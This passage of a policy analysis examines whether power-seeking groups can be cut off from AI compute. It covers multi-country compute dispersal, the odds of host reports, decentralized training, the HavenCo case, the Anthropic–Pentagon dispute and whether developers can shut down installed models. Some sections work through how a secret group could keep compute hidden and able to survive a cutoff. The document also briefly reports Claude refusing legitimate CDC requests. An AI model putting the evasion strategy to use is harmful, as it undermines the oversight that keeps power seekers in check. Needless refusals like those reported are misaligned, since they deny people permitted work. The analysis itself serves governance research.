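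A group of any size would probably regain compute gradually. A ruler who lost 100,000 accelerators might find 1,000 in the first week and use them for orders, police work and broadcasts. If the ruler had replaced most of the civil service with AI, 99% of that workforce would still be missing, and pensions, tax collection and hospital administration could stop for months.

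## Does spreading compute across countries protect a group or expose it?

Spreading compute over several countries protects a group that can afford more machines than it needs and does not depend on secrecy. It does little for a group that needs every machine, and it can harm one that must stay hidden. Replacing 10,000 accelerators after a cutoff can take months, so any group that expects a cutoff has a reason to rent in several places beforehand.

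### Four sites instead of one

Suppose a group runs all its AI at one site, and there is a 30% chance that someone cuts the site off within a year. The group has a 70% chance of keeping its compute. The 30% is invented, like the other probabilities here, because there have been too few cutoffs to measure the real ones.

Now suppose the group divides its machines equally among four sites in four countries. Each site again has a 30% chance of a cutoff, and losing one doesn't make losing another more likely.

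- All four survive with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%.
- Exactly three survive 41% of the time. There are four ways to lose one site, each with a probability of about 10.3%.
- Exactly two survive 26% of the time. There are six ways to lose two sites, each with a probability of about 4.4%.

At least three sites therefore survive 65% of the time, and at least two survive 92% of the time. On average the group keeps 70% of its machines whether it has one site or four. Spreading makes it very unlikely that the group loses everything but quite likely that it loses something. A group that needs three of its four sites is slightly worse off than with a single site, while one that can manage with two is much better off.

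To keep working with only two of its four sites, the group has to put half of the compute it needs at each one, so it pays for twice as much as it uses. A group that needs 10,000 accelerators would have to rent 20,000, which would cost about $4.8 million to $5.8 million a day at SpaceX's recent price for small clusters. A poorer group could plan to do less work after a cutoff, for example by running its police and propaganda systems and delaying tax collection.

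### One order and many hosts

The calculation so far leaves out events that stop all the sites together, such as American sanctions on a group whose four providers are all American. If there is also a 20% chance of such an event, each figure must be multiplied by 0.8. The single site then survives 56% of the time, at least three of four sites survive 52% of the time, and at least two survive 73% of the time. Adding more sites cannot raise the group's chance of keeping enough compute above 80%.

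More hosts also mean more people who might discover what the group is doing. If each of the four hosts has a 10% chance of finding out and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), compared with 10% for a single host.

The table compares several ways of spreading the machines. Its last column assumes the group is secret and one report is enough to end its access everywhere.

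| Sites | What each site holds | Compute paid for | Enough survives, separate cutoffs only | With the 20% order added | At least one host reports | Enough survives if one report ends everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything needed | 1× | 70% | 56% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | A third | 1.33× | 65% | 52% | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | Everything needed | 2× | 91% | 73% | 19% | 59% |
| 4 | Half | 2× | 92% | 73% | 34% | 48% |
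| 8 | A quarter | 2× | 94% | 75% | 57% | 32% |

For the same money, two full-size sites protect the group almost as well as four or eight smaller ones, and fewer hosts could report it. A secret group would still do better with two hosts than with four if each host had only a 1% chance of reporting it. If that chance were 10%, a secret group with eight hosts would do worse than if it had stayed at one site.

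The last column is probably too pessimistic, because a report doesn't always lead to a cutoff. Microsoft took 50 days to act after newspapers exposed what Unit 8200 was doing. The table also covers only one year and leaves out the possibility of replacing lost sites. A group that could find new machines within weeks would do better, although an order closing all its sites would probably also make replacements hard to find.

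Each additional site usually needs another copy of the weights, which someone could steal. It may also need more staff, and Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that each extra employee is a possible informer. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as much more effective against private groups than against states.

A group couldn't hide 100,000 accelerators of its own by putting them in a remote country. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, using satellite and permit data. A tenant in someone else's data center is harder to spot, because satellite images show the building but not who is renting the machines.

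### Which causes do the sites share?

Engineers use the term common-cause failure for one event that disables several supposedly independent systems. Sites in different countries can share many such causes.

| Shared cause | How widely sites share it | How quickly it would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Home state of the providers | Very widely, since American companies own most rentable compute | Hours to days |
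| One account or control system | All sites rented from one provider, and sometimes others that rely on it | Minutes |
| Software | All sites running the same product | Minutes for a bad update, months for a lapsed licence |
| Payment | All sites paid through the same bank or currency | Days to weeks |
| Chip origin | Nearly all sites outside China, and many inside it | Years |
| Regional war | Neighbouring hosts | Hours |

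Sites that depend on one control system can fail together by accident. On 12 June 2025, a faulty policy setting spread through Google Cloud worldwide within seconds and crashed the software that checks customers' requests. Services failed in every region, and some took hours to recover. Railway's 2026 outage spread beyond Google because Railway's machines elsewhere relied on a control system at Google. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, whichever cloud or country they were in.

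Chip origin is the vulnerability that sites most widely share, but cutting off chip supplies takes much longer to have an effect. The US government could stop new supplies to four sites at once, but the chips already installed would run for years.

A group whose bank closes its account can't pay any of its hosts, whatever country they are in, though a provider may tolerate an unpaid bill for a few weeks. When Visa, MasterCard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, they did far more damage than the hosting companies that dropped it.

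A single event can also cut off sites in several countries. If a group has sites in France, Poland, Ireland and Spain, one EU decision could freeze its money in all four. The strikes of March 2026 damaged Amazon data centers in two neighbouring Gulf states, the UAE and Bahrain, so a customer that used Bahrain as a backup for the UAE could lose both.

Some causes of a shutdown are independent from site to site. A fire in Malaysia doesn't make a fire in Norway more likely, and the same is true of most power cuts, landlords' bankruptcies and local police raids. Spreading compute across countries works well against all of these, which is why ordinary companies do it. But the most serious threat to a group seeking power is a government that wants to stop it, and that government will look for whatever the sites have in common.

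A group could try to escape the 80% limit by using providers from rival powers. Suppose it has two full-size sites, one with an American provider and one with a Chinese provider, and each government has a separate 20% chance of ordering a cutoff. Each site then has a 56% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 81%, compared with 73% if both were under the same government. If the group instead has four half-size sites, two under each government, its chance of having enough compute rises only from 73% to 74%, because if one government orders a cutoff, both remaining sites must work. Rival providers help much more if either can carry the whole load alone, but that is barely possible at large scale because Chinese companies have too few accelerators to spare.

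### Inference splits easily, training less so

A group that only runs a finished model can divide the work among small clusters with little loss, and if one site shuts down, its users can switch to another. Sending a request from Europe to a data center in Asia adds perhaps a quarter of a second, which hardly matters to someone waiting for a written report.

A group may be able to split a model across hosts without giving each one a full copy. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way for many participants to train and run a model together without anyone assembling the full weights. This would reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk of a cutoff. If four hosts each held a different quarter of the model, the group would need all four, and its chance of keeping the model running would fall to 24%. It could keep duplicates of each part, but it would then be paying for spare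 machines again.

Training is harder to split because the chips have to share updates to the weights several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model with 671 billion weights on machines that upload 60 megabits a second, a typical speed for a home connection. Sending each update out and back at 32 bits per weight moves about 43 trillion bits, which takes eight days. Training needs about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take around 5,000 years.

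Rich companies can solve this by building faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a training run spread over 23 American sites drawing 10 gigawatts in total. The sites take about five seconds to process each batch, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre lets them exchange results in under a quarter of a second. Training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The analysis also lists drawbacks, including extra points of failure and different permit rules in each place.

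This design stays within one country. Each link would carry 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic. A group that wanted such links between continents would need many new cables and the consent of every country where they came ashore. Companies have already trained several leading models across multiple data centers, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), but companies that large can build their own networks.

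The alternative is to communicate less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, and then the sites combine their changes. This cuts the traffic about 500-fold but slightly reduces the model's quality, and the reduction grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI concludes from later experiments that a group using eight sites would need about 1.5 times as much compute as a group using one to get an equally good model. If the penalty grows evenly with each doubling of the number of sites, four sites would need about 1.3 times as much.

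Early versions of DiLoCo still made every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removed this wait. Each site sends pieces of its model to a central synchronizer, which combines whatever has arrived and leaves out any site that has stopped sending. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that failed often, divided into eight groups, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a standard method that reorganises after each failure. In experiments, models with up to 9 billion weights scored about as well as models trained in the usual way.

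*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports another test, in which Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional methods over those links. In a simulation of eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second and the standard one needed 198. Average benchmark scores were 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for the standard one.

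A site that a government has shut down looks much like a broken-down one to the training software, so a training run could probably survive a cutoff at one site. But Google trained only a 12-billion-weight model, about one eightieth the size of a trillion-weight model, across four regions that all belonged to one company in one country. The sites also depend on a shared synchronizer, and cutting them off from it would leave them training separate models until the group set up another.

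Other researchers have further lowered the link speeds needed for training, also on fairly small models or in tests of speed alone. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) compares eight accelerators joined by links of 300 megabits a second with eight joined by links of 100 gigabits a second. Without compression, training was more than 20 times slower on the slow links, but compression made it almost as fast as on the fast links. *SPICE* (November 2026) reported a method whose speed hardly changed when the links slowed from 10 gigabits to 1 gigabit a second, while ordinary methods slowed down.

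Splitting the model itself between distant sites is harder. *PowerScale* (2026) notes that this requires constant, fast communication, and that communication overhead is orders of magnitude higher over long-distance networks than inside a data center. *FoMoE* (2026) describes a design that avoids keeping a full copy of the model at every site, intended for links of about 1 gigabit per second between data centers and 200 gigabits per second within them.

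At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the public internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. The internet runs' compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI doubted they would catch up this decade. Improving an existing model by trial and error is easier to spread out, because much of the work is inference, or generating answers. The company Prime Intellect did this with more than 800 machines.

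The problem is smaller for most groups seeking power, because they could take an existing model, which needs no large training run, and spread the work of running it.

### Do hosts compete, or does each hold a veto?

A wealthy group can get governments to compete to host its computing. Emirati and Saudi officials are both courting American AI companies, and countries have competed for foreign money for decades with offers such as low taxes, secret bank accounts and easy ship registration. If four governments want the group's business and it needs only two of them, none can ask for too much without losing it.

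By the same arithmetic, each host has more bargaining power when the group can spare fewer sites. If the group needs two of its four sites, losing one host lowers its chance of keeping enough compute from 92% to 78%, ignoring causes that could cut off several sites at once. If it needs three, the chance falls from 65% to 34%. If it needs all four, any one host can end the operation. A host that knows this can raise the rent or demand a say in how the group uses its AI.

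If a group needs two of its four sites, a foreign government has to win over three hosts to stop it, but only two if the group needs three sites. Spare capacity therefore makes the group harder to cut off as well as harder to blackmail.

A host country gains bargaining power once the machines are in place. The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift for multinational companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and it became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before an oil company drills, it can choose between countries, so they have to offer good terms. After it has spent its money on wells it can't move, the host can raise taxes or take a share. A group that builds its own data center abroad is in the same position. A group that rents can leave more easily if other hosts have room.

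Competition between hosts can also end suddenly. Swiss banks competed for foreign customers who wanted secrecy for most of the twentieth century. In 2009, the United States made UBS pay $780 million and hand over the names of some American clients, and in 2010 Congress threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on certain payments from the US unless they reported their American customers. Most large banks worldwide complied because none could do without the American market. A host that needs American chips for its next data center is vulnerable in much the same way. If Washington can threaten to cut off every host's supply of chips, it doesn't need to outbid the group in each country.

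### HavenCo

In 2000, a group of American entrepreneurs tried to sell data hosting beyond the reach of any government. Their company, HavenCo, put servers on a Second World War anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the independent Principality of Sealand. HavenCo offered to host material that was illegal elsewhere, such as online casinos, and to keep company records where no court could demand them.

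*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) reconstructs HavenCo's history from company documents, British government files and the founders' own accounts. The business plan projected revenue of up to $65 million in the third year, but the company ended up with about ten customers, most of them gambling sites.

The company had prepared for a hostile Britain by planning network links to several countries, a satellite backup, and armed guards with heavy machine guns. But it suffered a two-month outage because the firm that provided service over its cable to England went bankrupt in the dot-com crash. The satellite link it used instead carried only 128 kilobits a second, roughly as much as a good home connection at the time.

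HavenCo's founders worried least about their host, the Bates family of Sealand. Their plan described a breach of contract by the family as the "only risk" from Sealand, and they thought it unlikely because the company would control the platform once it had moved in. In 2002, a Malaysian businessman wanted to stream films from Sealand without the studios' permission. The Bates family refused without being ordered to, because they were afraid that the United States would press Britain and that Britain would press Sealand.

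Ryan Lackey, a co-founder who ran much of the operation, decided to leave. He later said the Bates family had broken an agreement with him within days, kept his computers and in effect "nationalized" the company. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this and says he too put a lot of work into HavenCo and received almost nothing. The company's website went offline in 2008.

Grimmelmann argues in *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that HavenCo failed because it had too little law to rely on. It had rejected the courts of every established country, so it had nobody to appeal to when its host turned against it. Social Media Collective's *Why Data Havens Don't Work* (2012) gives a shorter version of this argument. Legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu had earlier blamed HavenCo's failure on governments' power over banks and other intermediaries, an account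 Grimmelmann calls incomplete but not wrong.

HavenCo is weak evidence about what a determined government could do, since neither Britain nor the United States tried to shut it down. It is much stronger evidence about small hosts. A host with no courts, few other sources of income and a powerful neighbour may give up a customer at the first sign of trouble, and a group with only one host can't go elsewhere. HavenCo's founders had hoped to open in other small countries, which might have weakened the Bates family's veto, but they never had enough customers to pay for it.

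### A state, a company and a secret group

Spreading compute across countries helps a state with allies the most. Such a state can pay for spare capacity and sign treaties with its hosts, and it can do so openly, so reports by hosts don't threaten it. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine copied much of its government's data to cloud data centers in other countries, where Russian missiles were much less likely to reach it.

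Spreading compute across allied countries may not protect a group, because the allies can all cut it off together. Soldiers overthrew Niger's president on 26 July 2023, and four days later the regional bloc of West African states closed its borders with Niger and froze the country's assets. Nigeria, which supplied most of Niger's electricity, soon cut off the supply. If Niger had placed its compute in four neighbouring countries, it could have lost access to all of it after a single summit. The soldiers stayed in power anyway, and the bloc lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024.

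Spreading compute protects an AI company from its suppliers but does little to protect it from its government. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, so a dispute with one of them wouldn't stop its work. Having several suppliers didn't help in June 2026, because the Commerce Department addressed its order to Anthropic itself. A Chinese company can spread its rentals more widely, but a single rule could still affect many of them. ByteDance and Tencent rent chips in Southeast Asia, and the American rule of November 2026 could affect providers throughout the region because it applies to the chips wherever they are.

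A clandestine group benefits least from spreading its compute. It has to worry about every host, and in the table it does best with two sites. One that needs only 100 accelerators may do better to rely on a single host and find another within days if it loses the first. A clandestine group also has little bargaining power, because a host that works out who it is can raise the price or sell the information, and the group can't take the host to court.

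## What if the power seeker controls the government or the provider?

A group that controls the American government doesn't have to fear an American cutoff, and it can order cutoffs against its opponents. A group that runs a company with its own data centers has no cloud provider or landlord to cut it off, though governments can still stop it. Unlike a clandestine group, neither has to hide from a host.

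### Who can still stop whom

The table lists the four kinds of power seeker and the parties that could cut them off. AI company leaders have two rows because owning the machines makes a big difference. "Instrument" means that the group can give that party orders.

| Power seeker | Provider | Home state | Export-control authority | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president, or a faction that controls the executive branch | Can refuse, but risks punishment or an order to serve | Instrument, except for the courts and Congress | Instrument | Instrument for sites in the US; foreign hosts can stop the rest |
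| Leaders of an AI company that rents its machines | Can stop them | Can stop them | Can restrict foreign users and sites, but has little power over Americans at home | Can stop sites on its soil |
| Leaders of an AI company that owns its machines | Instrument | Can stop them | Same as for a company that rents | Can stop sites on its soil |
| Foreign ruler | American provider can stop the ruler; a national one is probably an instrument | Can order its own providers to stop | Can block new chips | Instrument for sites at home; foreign hosts can stop the rest |
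| Armed movement, criminal network or conspiracy | Can stop it, after noticing it | Can stop it, after identifying it | Can block sales to known front companies | Can raid the site |

An American president would be by far the hardest power seeker to cut off. The president can dismiss both the Treasury Secretary, who oversees sanctions, and the Commerce Secretary, who oversees export controls. Most of the world's AI compute is also in the United States, so foreign hosts acting together could probably switch off only about a tenth of the compute that American companies own.

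Heads of government elsewhere have much less control. A European prime minister who rented compute from Microsoft and tried to exceed the limits of the office could face American sanctions, unless the US government approved. China's leaders are the main exception, because they have Chinese providers and a 2017 law that requires companies to assist state intelligence work.

### Turning the powers on rivals

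A president who wanted to disable an opponent's AI could start by asking the compute provider to cut the opponent off. Amazon's standard terms, for example, let it drop a customer at a government's request. If the opponent had foreign helpers, the Treasury could sanction them. IEEPA, the main sanctions law, requires a threat from abroad, but courts rarely question a president's judgement that one exists.

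Judges sometimes limit what a president can do under that law. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that it doesn't authorise tariffs, about ten months after President Trump used it to impose them on most of the world. An opposition party that lost access to its AI for that long could lose an election before a court ruled in its favour. Congress can pass a resolution to end a national emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 over the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

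Companies may also give in when they have a good chance of winning in court. In 2025 Trump issued orders against several large law firms that had employed or represented his opponents, threatening their government work and access to federal buildings. Four firms sued, and all four won in the district courts. Nine others made deals with him, promising a total of about $940 million in free legal work. Cloud companies have more government business to lose than law firms do.

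### Orders to keep serving

A captured government could also force companies to serve it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the act protects companies that comply from claims by customers whose orders are affected. In January 2001, gas suppliers wanted to stop selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility close to bankruptcy, and the government used the act to make them continue.

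The act could therefore let the government get compute ahead of other customers. If it ordered 100,000 accelerators from Amazon, Amazon might have to take them from other tenants, and the president's opponents could lose theirs without being named in any order.

Forcing a company to change its product would be harder. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company can generally reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. An AI developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that it wants the same model and that only the contract needs to change. An order to retrain the model to remove its refusals would demand much more, and the developer might claim that the order violated its freedom of speech. No court has ruled on these arguments.

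Courts have overturned a government takeover of private companies before. In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks after the seizure.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The dispute is the best evidence so far of what an AI developer can do against its own government. In its August order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

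American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill autonomously and that existing law hadn't foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI labs to accept the same terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A senior official told Axios it was unworkable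 to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and stop anyone connected with the department from working with it. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

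Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to make the transition. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during those months. Anthropic was therefore under pressure to keep serving the military even as the military banned it, though Amodei had already offered to help the military move to another supplier.

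Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury removed it by the end of that week. The Pentagon, which was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations and other work, gave its own offices 180 days to remove it. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* put the time needed at three months or more.

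### An order that could have cut off Anthropic's compute

About an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both sell to the military, and they own most of the machines Anthropic rents. If they had taken Hegseth literally, they would have had to close Anthropic's accounts, and Anthropic would have lost most of its compute.

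The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower, excluding the company only from work on national security systems. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said that week that they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon. By April, defence contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Government lawyers later argued in court that only the formal designation, not Hegseth's post, had legal consequences.

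The cloud companies therefore declined to carry out the broadest version of the order. But they had an easy legal reason to refuse, and Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. They might well have obeyed a signed order addressed to them.

The dispute still hurt Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the ban, and it estimated that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

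The government also needed something from Anthropic. A developer can decide who gets its next model, even if it can't take back an old one. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo that called the company a security threat, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports cited by the judge, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using it around then.

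### Could Anthropic switch off an installed model?

The court filings indicate that Anthropic could not switch off a copy of Claude already running on the Pentagon's national security systems. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, testified that once the company supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it can't access, alter or shut it down. It also can't see what users type. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test any replacement before it is installed.

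The military's version of Claude has a monitoring tool that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. The two restrictions in dispute were promises in a contract that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

This evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down its control. But the government had every reason to contradict it and didn't. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and dealt only with the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Anthropic also told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

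The filings settle the question only for installed models. Anthropic has far more control over its ordinary online service, where its software can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The cloud company or contractor running an installed model could presumably still shut down the machines, since the filings describe only what Anthropic can do.

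*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 June that some NSA staff could no longer use Mythos 5. This is weak evidence that a developer can cut off a spy agency. The Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products at the time, and the June export-control order had led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5. Either government measure is a more likely cause than a decision by Anthropic to punish the NSA.

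### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders on 26 March, 27 days after they were announced. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that it targets covert acts, not an open disagreement over a contract.

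The law also gave Congress a formal role in checking the designation by requiring Hegseth to explain to lawmakers which milder measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without that explanation, and Congress didn't ask for more.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation, saying it was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

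The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, regardless of Anthropic's motives. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice.

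The ruling could also affect cloud companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, raises the question of whether a cloud provider would become a supply chain risk by saying it would shut off a government that didn't pay its bills. If so, the Pentagon could exclude providers for being able to cut it off and keep those that promise not to. Israel reportedly got a similar promise in its Project Nimbus contract.

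The Pentagon's position has a reasonable basis. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Few people would want a software company to overrule an elected government in the middle of a battle. But the government decides first what counts as lawful, so a president who was breaking the law could make the same demand, and a court might not review the decision for months.

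On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

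### Companies that own their machines

Google, Meta and SpaceX run their models mostly in their own data centers, and their leaders are hard to remove. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, Google's two founders hold just over half at its parent company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. A board that discovered a plot could object, but the controlling shareholders could usually replace the board.

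These leaders could also cut off their tenants, which include rival AI developers. Musk may already have done something similar with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In July 2025, Reuters reported that he had ordered engineers to switch it off over parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

The home state can stop such a company most directly. With a warrant, federal agents can enter its data centers, seize servers and arrest its executives. The company can't move hundreds of thousands of accelerators out of the country to avoid seizure.

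Power suppliers could also stop the machines, but an American utility generally can't disconnect a paying customer without legal grounds. Generating power on site, as SpaceX does near Memphis with gas turbines, makes a site less dependent on the utility but more dependent on a gas pipeline. A gigawatt of gas generation at 40% efficiency burns about 5.7 million cubic metres of gas a day, far more than a site could practically store.

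Employees have sometimes changed a company's decisions. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google didn't renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Staff can also protect a leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

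A government may hesitate to act against a company it relies on. During a public quarrel in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA uses to carry astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the government couldn't do without most of them.

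### Does a president need the companies?

A sceptic can reply that even a head of government needs many private operators to cooperate. The best evidence is from January 2021, when Twitter and Facebook suspended President Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol. But he had less than two weeks left in office, and his successor was already known. After he returned to power, Facebook's parent Meta, Twitter's successor X, and YouTube, which had also suspended him, paid a total of about $60 million to settle his lawsuits over the suspensions.

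The Anthropic dispute only partly supports the sceptic. Anthropic refused its government's terms, sued, and kept its compute and most of its customers. But the Pentagon didn't need Anthropic in particular, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. If a president needs a model from only one of four leading labs, and each lab independently has a 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time.

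Compute is concentrated too. Any of the largest cloud companies could supply 100,000 accelerators by moving other customers off its machines, so the president might need only one company's cooperation. A government could also install models in its own disconnected data centers beforehand, and the developer then couldn't shut them down.

Refusing to work is also a slower way to stop a government that relies on AI than one that relies on people. Soldiers can weaken a coup by staying in their barracks, and officials can weaken a new regime by staying home. If cloud engineers stay home, the accelerators keep running until something breaks that software can't fix. After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he cut its staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 within six months, and the site had more faults but stayed online. To stop a president's AI quickly, someone with the right access would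 have to act openly against the government while it still controlled the police.
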